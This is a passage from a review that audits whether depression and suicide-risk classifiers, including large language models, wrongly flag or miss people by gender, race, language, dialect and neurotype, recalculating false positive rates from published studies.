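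A marker that works only for white users could cause both false alarms and missed cases among Black users. Some who aren't depressed would get high scores because they say "I" a lot, and some who are depressed would get low scores because they don't. Rai and colleagues measured how well language tracks depression severity but did not set a threshold, so their results don't show which error would be more common.

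### False positive rates in interview transcripts

Later studies have turned to large language models, which can classify text without special training. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) used DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews in which participants spoke to an on-screen interviewer controlled by a hidden person. These interviews are closer to chatbot conversations than tweets are. The reference standard was each participant's score on the PHQ-8, an eight-item depression questionnaire. Gender was missing for three people, which left 101 men, 19 of them depressed, and 85 women, 23 of them depressed.

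Junias and colleagues compared two models. They fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa, a small language model already trained on mental-health text, on the interviews. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, one, three or five labelled interviews in its prompt and had it classify the others, repeating each test 20 times.

They concluded that GPT-4o-mini was less biased by gender. Their measure was "equalised odds", but they calculated it as one minus the difference in recall, so a score of 1 means equal recall. The usual definition also requires equal false positive rates, which the paper does not report. They can be recovered from the figures it does report, because balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate (FPR):

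FPR = 1 − (2 × balanced accuracy − recall)

For men with the one-example prompt, this gives 1 − (2 × 0.69 − 0.74) = 0.36. The table shows the results for both models before any attempt to reduce bias. The false positive rates are approximate because they come from rounded averages over small groups.

| | Recall, men | Recall, women | Derived FPR, men | Derived FPR, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa | 39% | 53% | 5% | 8% |
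| GPT-4o-mini, one example | 74% | 81% | 36% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini, three examples | 73% | 71% | 35% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini, five examples | 77% | 79% | 39% | 25% |

Given three examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.98 on the study's fairness measure, which is close to perfectly fair. Yet it wrongly flagged 35% of the men and 19% of the women who were not depressed. An audit that checked only recall would have missed these false alarms.

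The gap also reverses between the models. The fine-tuned model wrongly flagged slightly more women (8% of 62, or about five) than men (5% of 82, or about four). The reversal is weak evidence because the counts differ by only about one person.

GPT-4o-mini's gap is larger but still uncertain. A different calculation, from precision and the group sizes, gives false positive rates of about 28% for men and 15% for women with one example in the prompt. Both rates are lower than in the first calculation, but the gap is again 13 percentage points. Junias and colleagues report that several differences between men and women are highly significant, but their tests compare 20 runs on the same participants. Those tests show that the result does not depend much on which example was in the prompt. They don't show whether it would hold for other men and women. With groups this small, the gap has a standard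 error of about 7.5 points, so a true gap of zero is unlikely but possible.

In this study, men who were well got more false alarms from the language model, the opposite of what the pronoun findings would lead us to expect. The paper doesn't explain why. Its short error analysis covers only the fine-tuned model and includes a man whom that model may have flagged because he talked about how evil the world is and about feeling "a little nervous, scared".

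The pattern by race was different. The fine-tuned model's recall was 71% for white participants, 46% for Black participants and zero for Hispanic participants. The derived false positive rates were 20%, 4% and zero. The model flagged white participants more often whether or not they were depressed, as if it applied a lower threshold to them, so Black and Hispanic participants had fewer false alarms but more missed cases. Only three Hispanic participants were depressed, so their recall figure means little. The error analysis also describes a Hispanic participant whom the model wrongly flagged, perhaps because of phrases such as "I don't even know". This contradicts the false positive rate of zero unless the example came from a different training run.

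For GPT-4o-mini, the paper reports balanced accuracy by race (0.84 for Black, 0.69 for Hispanic and 0.66 for white participants with one example) but not recall. It reports a 26-point recall gap between Black and white participants, but not which group had the higher recall. Because balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, the recall and specificity gaps must add up to twice the difference in balanced accuracy, or 36 points. If recall was higher for Black participants, their specificity was about 10 points higher too. If it was lower, their specificity was about 62 points higher. In both cases, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged white participants more often than Black participants. The same calculation doesn't show the direction of the difference for Hispanic participants.

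### Why accuracy says little about false alarms

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on a larger set of 555 interviews about stressful experiences. Trained clinicians had assessed every participant with the SCID, a structured diagnostic interview, which is a stronger reference standard than a questionnaire. But the paper reports only accuracy by sex, age and race, meaning the share of participants the model classified correctly.

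| Accuracy | Depression, men | Depression, women | Anxiety, men | Anxiety, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

All five models were more accurate about depression in men than in women. Zhu and colleagues call this the clearest difference between the sexes, although the gap for anxiety is wider in the two newest GPT models. A higher rate of depression among women could produce such a gap by itself, because accuracy depends heavily on the base rate. Only 14.6% of the participants had depression, so a model that never flagged anyone would be right about 85% of them. If depression was 1.9 times as common among the women as among the men, as US surveys find in the general population, then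 roughly 10% of the men and 19% of the women in this sample had it. The model that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate for men and 81% for women, almost exactly what GPT-4.1 Mini achieved.

Occasionally accuracy is low enough to show a minimum rate of false alarms. GPT-4o Mini was right about anxiety for 49% of all participants, so it was wrong about roughly 283 people. Only 150 participants had an anxiety disorder, so even if it missed all of them, the other 133 or so errors must be false alarms. That is about a third of the 405 people without the disorder. The true rate is probably higher, but the published figures don't include separate rates for men and women.

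The gaps by race were smaller and less consistent. For depression, every model was 3 to 8 points less accurate for non-white participants. For post-traumatic stress disorder, accuracy was almost the same for both groups. For anxiety, four models were 8 to 15 points less accurate for non-white participants, and GPT-4.1 Mini was equally accurate for both groups. About 78% of the sample was white, and Zhu and colleagues had to combine everyone else into one group.

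Zhu and colleagues' analysis of GPT-4.1 Mini's missed cases suggests one possible cause of unequal recall. When the model explained its answers on anxiety cases, it mentioned symptoms more often for the cases it missed than for those it caught, but it also mentioned coping and social support more often. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers. But if signs of coping make the model less likely to flag a case, it would more often miss people who habitually emphasize how well they are managing. Zhu and colleagues did not check whether any group was affected more than others.

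### When the text states an identity

In the interviews, a model could only pick up on someone's race or gender through what they said and how they said it. Another method is to state the identity and keep everything else the same. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, published in Nature Medicine. They wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. One version gave no identity, and the other 31 each had a label such as a race, an income level, homelessness or a sexual orientation. Nine language models recommended what to do with each patient, and the researchers analysed more than 1.7 million answers.

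The models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental-health assessment for patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, they recommended a mental-health assessment about six to seven times as often as the clinical details justified. The audit compared the models' recommendations with physicians' judgements and with each model's own answers when the same case had no label.

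The clinical details were identical, so differences in symptoms or style of speech cannot explain the result. This is the most direct evidence that identity alone can raise the chance of an unnecessary mental-health recommendation. One defense of the models is that depression and suicidal thoughts are more common among LGBTQIA+ people, so the label does carry information about risk. As the calibrated example in the previous section showed, a group with a higher base rate will get more false flags even from a score that is right on average. A modest rise in estimated risk could also multiply recommendations if many patients were just below a model's threshold for recommending an assessment.

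That defence is limited, because physicians who judged the same details did not find the extra assessments necessary, and a patient with a broken wrist gains little from a mental-health referral based on their sexuality. The finding also does not transfer directly to chatbot distress classifiers, which are usually smaller models with their own training data, whereas Omar and colleagues tested general-purpose models that gave medical advice. Chat users also rarely state their identity outright, though a man who mentions his husband reveals much the same information.

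The results for race seem to conflict with the interview findings, in which GPT-4o-mini flagged Black participants by mistake less often than white ones, but the two experiments test different things. A model may overreact to the word "Black" in a patient description and still fail to recognise depression in the way some Black people talk about it, so an audit would need to test for both problems.

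### Suicide prediction from health records

Models that predict suicide from health records mostly use diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits, so they provide little evidence about language. But they cover far more people than any study of text and show some of the largest reported differences by race.

The best-known audit is by Coley, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models*. They used about 14 million mental-health visits in seven US health systems to test whether models could identify visits followed by a suicide within 90 days. When they flagged the 10% of visits with the highest scores, one model caught about 62% of the suicides among white patients and about 10% among Black patients. It also caught few of the suicides among patients whose race was not recorded. The gap in missed suicides is large, but the figure for Black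 patients is based on few deaths.

Shortreed, Walker, Coley and colleagues (2023) found much smaller differences in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*. They used data from 25.8 million visits by 3.1 million people and mainly predicted suicide attempts, which are more common than suicide deaths. They compared groups by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For attempts within 90 days of a visit to a mental-health specialist, the AUC of their best overall model ranged from 0.838 to 0.863 across racial and ethnic groups, and was 0.865 for women and 0.843 for men.

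The choice of outcome may explain much of the contrast. Even in this very large dataset, there were so few suicide deaths among Black, Native American and Pacific Islander patients that the researchers did not calculate confidence intervals for them. In the test data, suicide followed 0.002% of mental-health specialty visits by Black patients, or about eight visits. A model can predict suicide attempts well in a group and still fail to predict deaths, and there may be too few deaths to tell.

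Small numbers are an even bigger problem in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), which tested several models on 755,322 visits at one Massachusetts health system. A suicide attempt followed 0.15% of visits within 90 days. In some tests, recall for Black patients was zero, but the test data included only one Black patient with a suicide attempt among the primary-care visits and twelve among the mental-health visits. With one case, recall can only be 0% or 100%. Even if a model missed all twelve, its true recall could plausibly be as high as 25%. The result is consistent with what Coley and colleagues found but adds little evidence for it.

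Josselyn and colleagues also found lower recall for Hispanic patients. Specificity was similar for Black and white patients, so false positive rates were too. Like Junias and colleagues, they report an "equalised odds" measure that compares only recall, so it does not show whether false alarms differ between groups.

A study of teenagers found no statistically significant difference by race or sex in how well a model predicted suicide attempts from questionnaire answers. Tsui, Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, followed 130,028 patients aged 12 to 17 who had completed the PHQ-9M, a version of a standard depression questionnaire with four extra items. Within a year, 549 had a recorded first suicide attempt, including 200 Black and 261 white patients, so these estimates are much more precise than those from Massachusetts.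 The model's AUC was 0.79 for Black and 0.82 for white patients, and 0.79 for girls and 0.75 for boys.

Equal AUCs don't guarantee equal false alarms, though. AUC measures how well a model ranks people within a group, regardless of the threshold. In this study, 0.67% of girls and 0.18% of boys had a recorded attempt. With such different base rates, a model that ranks both groups equally well would still be likely to flag more girls than boys by mistake at a shared threshold. Tsui and colleagues do not report false positive rates by sex or race, so their result supports equal ranking but doesn't show whether false alarms are equal.

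None of these record studies reports results for gay, bisexual or transgender patients. Shortreed and colleagues explain that the health systems they studied had recorded only sex assigned at birth when they extracted the data.

### Does the PHQ-9 work the same way for everyone?

Several of these findings rely on the PHQ-9 or a similar questionnaire, either as a reference standard or as the input to a model. The PHQ-9 asks how often in the past two weeks someone has had each of nine symptoms, such as low mood, tiredness, poor appetite and thoughts of self-harm. Each item scores 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more is a common cut-off for probable depression. If women reported more tiredness than equally depressed men, their scores would distort an audit in the same way as the shift workers' sleep answers in the previous section.

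The evidence on sex and race in the United States is reassuring. Patel, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) depression screener in U.S. adults*, analysed answers from 31,366 people in a national health survey. Unlike the suicide questionnaire that failed for autistic adults, the PHQ-9 passed their tests of measurement invariance across sex, race and ethnicity, and education, so researchers can reasonably compare average scores between these groups. The tests measure how well a statistical model fits overall, so a questionnaire can pass despite small differences in individual items, which matter most for people close to the cut-off. These results do not cover comparisons between countries or languages.

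The PHQ-9 can pass these tests and still identify different people as depressed than a diagnostic interview would. Aguirre and colleagues cite two large US surveys, one based on the PHQ-9 and the other on diagnostic criteria. The surveys found depression 1.89 and 1.86 times as common among women as among men. The PHQ-9 survey found no significant difference between racial groups, while the other found depression 1.25 times as common among white Americans as among other groups. The surveys covered different years and ages, so the instrument may not be the only reason for the difference. But a researcher testing whether a classifier over-flags Black users would start from a different base rate depending on which survey they used.

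The item about suicidal thoughts is a poor reference standard on its own. Among the teenagers in Tsui and colleagues' study who later attempted suicide, 67.9% had reported no thoughts of death or self-harm. If a classifier had flagged one of them before the attempt, an audit that treated this item as the truth would have counted the flag as a false alarm. The study doesn't break this figure down by sex or race, so it is unclear whether the item misses some groups more than others.

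### False alarms, misses and the tone of replies

Many recent studies of bias in mental-health chatbots examine how the chatbot talks to people after they reveal who they are, rather than false alarms. For *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 50 real questions from a counselling website and submitted each to ChatGPT in three forms: unchanged, with a statement that the writer was straight, and with a statement that the writer was, for instance, a lesbian or a transgender person. They ran each version three times and counted a behaviour as present if it occurred in any run.

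ChatGPT mentioned the writer's identity when replying to 39 of the 50 LGBTQIA+ versions and 2 of the 50 straight ones. In nine of its replies to the LGBTQIA+ versions, it dwelt on identity when the question did not call for it. When a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, ChatGPT said that being gay "can add an extra layer", for example through social pressure and past rejection, although he had mentioned neither. ChatGPT never refused to answer, and its practical advice was broadly similar across the versions.

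This tendency could matter for distress detection if a classifier also treated identity as a sign of suffering, as the emergency department results suggest some models do. But Callihoo and colleagues coded only the text of the replies, so their results do not show whether stating an identity makes a helpline banner more likely to appear.

Two other projects have the same limit. Haider, Gorti and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Equity in LLMs*, asked four models how being, say, Black or on a low income affects someone with a given condition, and found differences in the tone of the answers. Each question asked for a positive or negative effect, which invited a generalisation about the group. The source posts also had 1,074 tags for female but only 4 for Black. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, wrote versions of the same emotional-support conversation for people of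 different race, gender, age, religion and income, and scored the replies for qualities such as empathy and professionalism. The benchmark also tests whether models recognise a crisis, but separately from the comparison between groups.

The table sorts the evidence by the kind of error it describes. The studies in the third row may well reflect real differences in errors, but their measures do not separate false alarms from misses.

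| What the evidence concerns | Finding | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | GPT-4o-mini wrongly flags more men than women, and more white than Black people (derived from Junias and colleagues) | Interview transcripts |
| False alarms | More unnecessary mental-health assessments for patients with some LGBTQIA+ labels (Omar and colleagues) | Emergency department cases |
| Either error | Lower F1 for some people of colour (Aguirre and colleagues); weaker link between language and depression for Black people (Rai and colleagues); lower accuracy for women with depression as the target (Zhu and colleagues) | Tweets, Facebook posts, interview transcripts |
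| Misses | Lower recall for men, Black and Hispanic people in a fine-tuned model (Junias and colleagues) | Interview transcripts |
| Misses | Lower recall for Black patients (Coley and colleagues; Josselyn and colleagues, with very few cases) | Health records |
| Ranking only | Little or no difference by race or sex in predicting suicide attempts (Tsui and colleagues; Shortreed and colleagues) | Questionnaires, health records |
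| Tone of replies | More attention to identity, and more assumptions about it, for LGBTQIA+ users (Callihoo and colleagues); differences in tone between demographic groups (Haider and colleagues) | Chatbot replies |

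## Do culture and language change who is flagged?

Most of the audits by gender and race used English text from the United States, but distress classifiers have to score chatbot messages in many languages. Culture also shapes how people describe suffering, even when they write in English. In *Cross-cultural differences in language markers of depression online* (2018), Loveys, Torrez and colleagues studied the writing of 1,593 people with depression on the peer-support site 7 Cups of Tea, and observed that developers of depression classifiers rarely considered culture. Later studies compare languages directly, but most report only accuracy or similar averages. Two of the newer studies publish enough data to calculate false positive rates by language.

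### Idioms of distress

An idiom of distress is a culture's customary way of expressing suffering, which outsiders may take too literally or miss. The examples below are invented translations. Whether each would cause a false alarm or a missed case is an inference, because nobody appears to have counted a classifier's errors for individual idioms.

Classifiers would mostly miss people who express distress through bodily complaints, rather than falsely flag them. A widow who writes "my chest has been tight and my head heavy since the funeral" may be depressed, but a classifier trained on messages like "I feel hopeless" could take this for a medical question. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a clinical study in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients, but only 13% of white Australian patients, presented with bodily symptoms of depression.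 The usual explanation is stigma, since a physical complaint lets people seek help without being labelled mentally ill. If developers respond by treating every headache as a warning sign, the classifier will falsely flag people with the flu.

Religious language can lead to both false alarms and missed cases. An elderly believer might say "God may take me tonight, I am ready" out of ordinary piety, and a classifier that reacts to talk of dying would flag it. "I have put it all in God's hands" sounds like coping, but it may come from someone who has given up. In Zhu and colleagues' interview study, GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations mentioned coping more often in the anxiety cases it missed.

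Classifiers would probably miss some distress expressed as shame or family duty, because the writer describes a social failure without naming a feeling. "I cannot look my father in the face again" might follow a failed exam or precede a suicide attempt. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that models which look for direct emotional disclosure fail in cultures that value restraint. False alarms are a smaller risk. "I am a debt my parents can never recover" might be a conventional show of humility, but a classifier could mistake it for a belief that the writer is a burden.

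Set phrases about death lead to false alarms. Levantine Arabic has an endearment that translates word for word as "may you bury me", meaning that the speaker would find life without the other person unbearable. A classifier working from a literal translation could mistake a mother's affection for a wish to die. Training the classifier to ignore the phrase would remove those false alarms, but it would also miss the rare person who means it literally.

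### How language models picture depression elsewhere

Sakai and colleagues tested whether general-purpose language models reproduce the clinical pattern of more bodily symptoms in the East and more emotional ones in the West. They told each model to play a depressed person from Japan, China, India, the United States, Canada or Australia, and to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14, five of them bodily. Half of the prompts also told the model to consider the person's cultural background. The researchers ran each combination 100 times in English, then repeated the test for the three Asian countries in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi. They analysed five models after excluding a sixth that kept giving invalid answers.

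With English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model, prompt and number of symptoms matched the clinical pattern. When models could choose three or five symptoms, the share of bodily ones typically differed between East and West by 3 to 5 percentage points. Using the local language brought answers closer to the clinical pattern in 15 of the 30 combinations. The improvement was statistically significant only for DeepSeek's model, and GPT-4o moved further from the pattern in every setting. Averaged over all models, the language of the prompt made no significant difference (p = 0.90).

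The models mostly chose the same few symptoms for every country. In English, they picked fatigue 62% of the times they could have, depressed mood 59% and loss of interest 39%. In the local languages, fatigue and depressed mood hardly changed, loss of interest fell to 27%, and anger rose from 22% to 41%. The models almost never chose suicidal thoughts (0% in English, 6% in the local languages), and Sakai and colleagues suggest safety training may be the reason.

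This experiment measured which symptoms the models associate with depression. It did not test whom they would flag, so it has no false positive rate. The clinical pattern is also less firm than the experiment's design assumes, because it depends partly on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires. Sakai and colleagues suggest that mental-health chatbots could emphasise bodily symptoms for users from Eastern countries. A classifier adjusted this way might miss fewer depressed users from those countries, but it would also wrongly flag more who are merely tired.

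### The same words in two languages

In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) gave two models a short message from a friend who couldn't concentrate and had no energy, and asked how depressed the friend was on a scale from 0 to 100. They collected 200 ratings per model in each language. ChatGPT-4o's average was 68.2 in English and 66.7 in Chinese, a difference too small to matter much. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 62.9 in English but answered exactly 40 every time in Chinese. Its score for recommending a therapist was also lower in Chinese (46 out of 100, against 70 in English).

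With a threshold of 50, DeepSeek-V3 would flag the English message almost every time and the Chinese one never. The study cannot show which decision is wrong, because the friend is fictional and the message could describe either depression or a bad week. English speakers get extra false alarms if the friend is well, and Chinese speakers are missed more often if the friend is depressed.

Real crisis calls give some support to the idea that a model flags more in English. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) used 383 calls to Lebanon's national suicide-prevention helpline. The reference standard was the operators' record of each caller's answers to standard questions about suicidal thoughts. A call counted as high-risk if the caller had thought of a method, intended to act or had a plan. The researchers trained models separately on the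 Arabic transcripts and on English machine translations of them.

The paper's main comparison is between AceGPT, a model specialised in Arabic, on the Arabic text and Llama 3.3, a general model, on the English text, so both the model and the language change. Results for the other two combinations can be reconstructed from the published recall and F1 scores, and the table shows all four for the 60 test calls.

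| Model and text | High-risk calls found, of 18 | False alarms, of 42 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceGPT, Arabic | 12 | 3 | 7% |
| AceGPT, English translation | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| Llama 3.3, Arabic | 10 | 2 | 5% |
| Llama 3.3, English translation | 16 | 6 | 14% |

Llama flagged 12 of the 60 calls in Arabic and 22 in English. Its recall and false positive rate were both higher in English, as they would be with a lower threshold. AceGPT hardly changed, so the effect seems to depend on the model. The sample is so small that one call can change recall by more than five points, and Ma and colleagues caution that they cannot statistically distinguish the results in the two languages. They also dropped 29 of 438 calls because translation failed, but a live service would have to handle such messages.

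False alarms were more common when the models were used to detect milder signs (a wish to be dead or general thoughts of suicide). AceGPT's false positive rate was 28% on the Arabic text, and Llama's was 25% on the English. Ma and colleagues attribute the difficulty to wording that overlaps with ordinary distress. Set phrases about death would presumably add to that overlap.

### Similar averages, different false alarms

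*Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) compared English, Spanish and Dutch. People in a long-term study of depression had recorded themselves talking about something they were looking forward to, usually in about 30 words. The reference standard was a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-8 questionnaire. For each of seven language models, the researchers used the model's output to train a small classifier separately in each language.

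They report F1 and average recall, another name for balanced accuracy, but no false positive rates. In their first experiment, people with high and low scores were equally numerous, and this makes the missing rates recoverable. With average recall *U* and F1 score *F*,

recall = *F* × (1 − *U*) / (1 − *F*)

FPR = recall + 1 − 2*U*.

For FlanT5 in Dutch, *U* is 0.605 and *F* is 0.696, so recall is about 0.91 and the false positive rate is about 0.70. The table includes the six models whose figures correspond to whole numbers of recordings in all three languages.

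| Model | Derived FPR, English | Derived FPR, Spanish | Derived FPR, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5 | 26% | 36% | 70% |
| RoBERTa | 36% | 58% | 51% |
| MentalBERT | 52% | 15% | 42% |
| GPT-2 | 65% | 33% | 51% |
| BERT | 29% | 45% | 33% |
| LLaMA | 58% | 45% | 30% |

A classifier can have similar average recall across languages but very different false positive rates. LLaMA's average recall was 64% in English and 65% in both Spanish and Dutch, but it wrongly flagged 58% of English speakers with low scores and 30% of Dutch speakers with low scores. No language consistently had the most false alarms, so these gaps probably reflect small training runs more than differences between English and Dutch. The Spanish rates, for instance, appear to come from only 33 recordings of people with low scores. These classifiers are far too inaccurate to deploy.

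The language with the best performance depended on how Perez-Toro and colleagues balanced the data, though they conclude that performance was generally best in English. Averaged over the seven models, Spanish did best in the first experiment (68%, against 62% for English and 61% for Dutch). Dutch came first when they balanced the data by gender, and English when they balanced it by age.

### Studies that report only accuracy or F1

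In *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, Xu and Abdullah (2026) created 12 fictional patients with different levels of depression and had GPT-4o-mini interview each of them in English, Mandarin, Hindi and Bengali. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini, then read pairs of interviews and judged which patient was more depressed. Excluding ties, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly in 95% of English pairs and in 86% to 92% of pairs in the other languages. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 98% in English to 63% in Bengali. Llama 3 8B fell from 84% to 45%, no better than chance.

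The generated Bengali interviews may have been poorer than the English ones, but GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek's larger model, V3.2, got 92% and 91% right on the same interviews. Most of the drop must therefore come from the smaller models. That matters for chat because a company that scores every message has a reason to use a small model. However, the experiment measures ranking, so it cannot show whether the smaller models would flag too many Bengali speakers or too few.

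Machine translation also seems to lower performance. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on eight sets of posts about depression or suicide in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai, then repeated the test after translating the posts into English and back. They report that the loss varied by language, but in their tables it varies mainly by model. When the models were prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o's F1 score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets, and Gemma 2's fell by about 0.20. Such regular losses are surprising for datasets that differ in language, platform and topic, so the result needs replication.

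Two other studies suggest that results from one setting transfer poorly to another. *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models* (2024) tested depression classifiers on Twitter users from seven countries and found that they performed worse for users in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Even the best models had significant gaps on depressed users, which suggests missed cases. *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a method meant to work in any language. On Chinese data, it did about as well as models trained only on Chinese, or better, but it did much worse on the final test set than during development.

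### Does a questionnaire mean the same thing in another country?

Perez-Toro and colleagues applied the same PHQ-8 cut-off in all three languages, which is fair only if equally depressed people in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam get similar scores. The evidence that they do is encouraging but incomplete.

*Charting the course of depression care*, a meta-analysis of 60 studies of the PHQ-9, found similar reliability across languages. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a questionnaire's items vary together, was 0.87 in both Chinese and English, 0.85 in Spanish and 0.90 in Quechua. But a questionnaire can be reliable in two languages and still give higher scores in one, because alpha would stay the same if every speaker of that language added a point to every answer.

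Tests of measurement invariance address this more directly, although many compare groups within one country. *Adaptation to San Martín Quechua and psychometric analysis* found that a Quechua version worked the same way across sex, age and education among its speakers in Peru. It also cites European research that found invariance across Dutch, Ghanaian, Turkish, Moroccan and Surinamese groups, which is closer to comparing cultures. Other versions have had little testing of this kind. *Psychometric Validation of the Kazakh Version of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* supports the reliability of the Kazakh translation, but its diagnostic accuracy and its equivalence to versions in other languages remain open questions.

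A failure of invariance would affect a classifier through its training labels. Sakai and colleagues cite research in which Chinese patients scored higher than Western patients on bodily items and were less likely to acknowledge psychological symptoms. Suppose someone would score 11 on the PHQ-9 if they answered frankly, but they put 0 instead of 1 for each of low mood, loss of interest and worthlessness. Their total falls to 8, below the usual cut-off of 10, so their messages are labelled "not depressed" in the training data and the classifier learns to miss people who write like them.

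If a questionnaire gives scores that are too high in one language, training texts in that language will be labelled "depressed" too often, and a multilingual classifier can learn to treat the language itself as a sign of depression. Everyone who writes in it would then start closer to the threshold for being flagged.

### Dialects and second languages

Such differences also exist within English. No published study appears to have tested whether distress classifiers give higher scores to speakers of African American English, a variety whose grammar includes the habitual "be" and double negatives. The common claim that they do is based on evidence from models that detect emotion or offensive language.

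*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion classifiers on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many features of African American English. The annotators who labelled the emotions in those tweets were all African Americans who spoke the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets with few dialect features and in 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often overall, but was 2.8 times as likely to make it on tweets with many dialect features as on those with few. SpanEmo's rates are high partly because the researchers counted any score of 0.05 or more as a detection.

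SpanEmo, however, missed sadness about three times as often in dialect-heavy tweets as in the others, and the other strong models missed it 1.3 to 1.5 times as often. A distress classifier that relies on anger might therefore flag African American English too often, and one that relies on sadness might miss distress in it. The safety filter in DistressBench fired mostly on agitated users, so it is at risk of flagging African American English too often.

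Evidence on depression does not support the claim either. Junias and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged Black participants less often than white ones, and Rai and colleagues found that models predicted depression poorly from Black users' posts. But both studies grouped people by race, and many Black Americans do not use the dialect.

The claim probably comes from toxicity classifiers, which score text for offensiveness. Dorn and colleagues cite earlier research in which widely used ones disproportionately flagged African American English. Swearing may be a shared cause, since profanity affected the ratings of emotion models and of annotators who did not speak the dialect more than those of annotators who did. A distress classifier trained on labels from people who do not speak the dialect could also overreact to swearing, but it might instead learn that swearing is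 a weak sign of suicide risk.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found a related bias in reward models, which score possible replies during a chatbot's training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less often on African American English, and they often gave higher scores to versions in mainstream white English. This could affect how a chatbot answers someone who writes in the dialect, but it is not evidence about who gets flagged.

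There is even less evidence about people who write English as a second language. A learner may translate a set phrase about death word for word and trigger a false alarm, or may know only "I am not good" to describe despair. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT-4o gave a slightly higher depression rating when told that the friends were native Chinese speakers living in China (68.6, against 66.3 for native English speakers in the United States). But the English message was fluent in both cases, so the experiment did not test a learner's phrasing. None of the comparisons between languages tested messages that switch language mid-sentence, as many bilingual people's messages do.

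## Are neurodivergent people flagged wrongly, missed, or both?

Neurodivergent people are those whose neurotype, or pattern of cognition, differs from the majority's. They include autistic people and people with ADHD, who often write differently from other speakers of their language and dialect. Some describe experiences very literally, and some find it hard to tell what they feel. A distress classifier could flag them too often when they are well, because their ordinary writing resembles that of someone in crisis, or miss them when they are in danger.

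Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether classifiers wrongly flag neurodivergent people or miss them, for chatbots or for any other kind of text. One obstacle is that the data rarely record neurotype. Many research classifiers are trained on Reddit posts, and *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026), which describes one of them, says an audit by demographic group is impossible because the data lack personal attributes. The available evidence comes from suicide questionnaires, a detector of AI-written text, and experiments on what language models assume about autistic people.

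### The case for each error

The argument for over-flagging starts with style. An autistic shopper might type "I am dying in here, the lights are killing me" as a fair description of sensory overload. Someone else might return to the same upsetting topic every night for a month because they want a complete answer. A third might write "I would rather talk to you than to people", which could be a lifelong preference or a sign of recent withdrawal. (These examples are invented.)

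Developers can build such errors into a classifier's instructions. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to be "ultra-sensitive" and to label any ambiguous content as suicidal. Its list of clues includes isolation, chronic pain and overwhelming stress. The model is one of several that vote on the label. An autistic person reported sending ChatGPT the message "at public pool, overwhelmed. I'm autistic. Help" and being pleased with the answer. The message doesn't mention death, but a model following that prompt would probably label it suicidal.

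The message comes from *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,984 social media posts by people who identified themselves as autistic.

Classifiers may miss neurodivergent people in distress partly because of masking, which means hiding autistic traits to pass as neurotypical. Someone practised at appearing fine may keep doing so in a crisis. Another possible reason is alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. A person with alexithymia might write "I have stopped eating and put my things in labelled boxes", and a classifier that relies on words such as "hopeless" would miss this. *The sequential mediating roles of alexithymia and interpersonal problems*, a study of Chinese college students, treats alexithymia as part of the link between autistic traits and suicidal thoughts. If that is right, some of the people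 at highest risk are also among the least able to describe their feelings.

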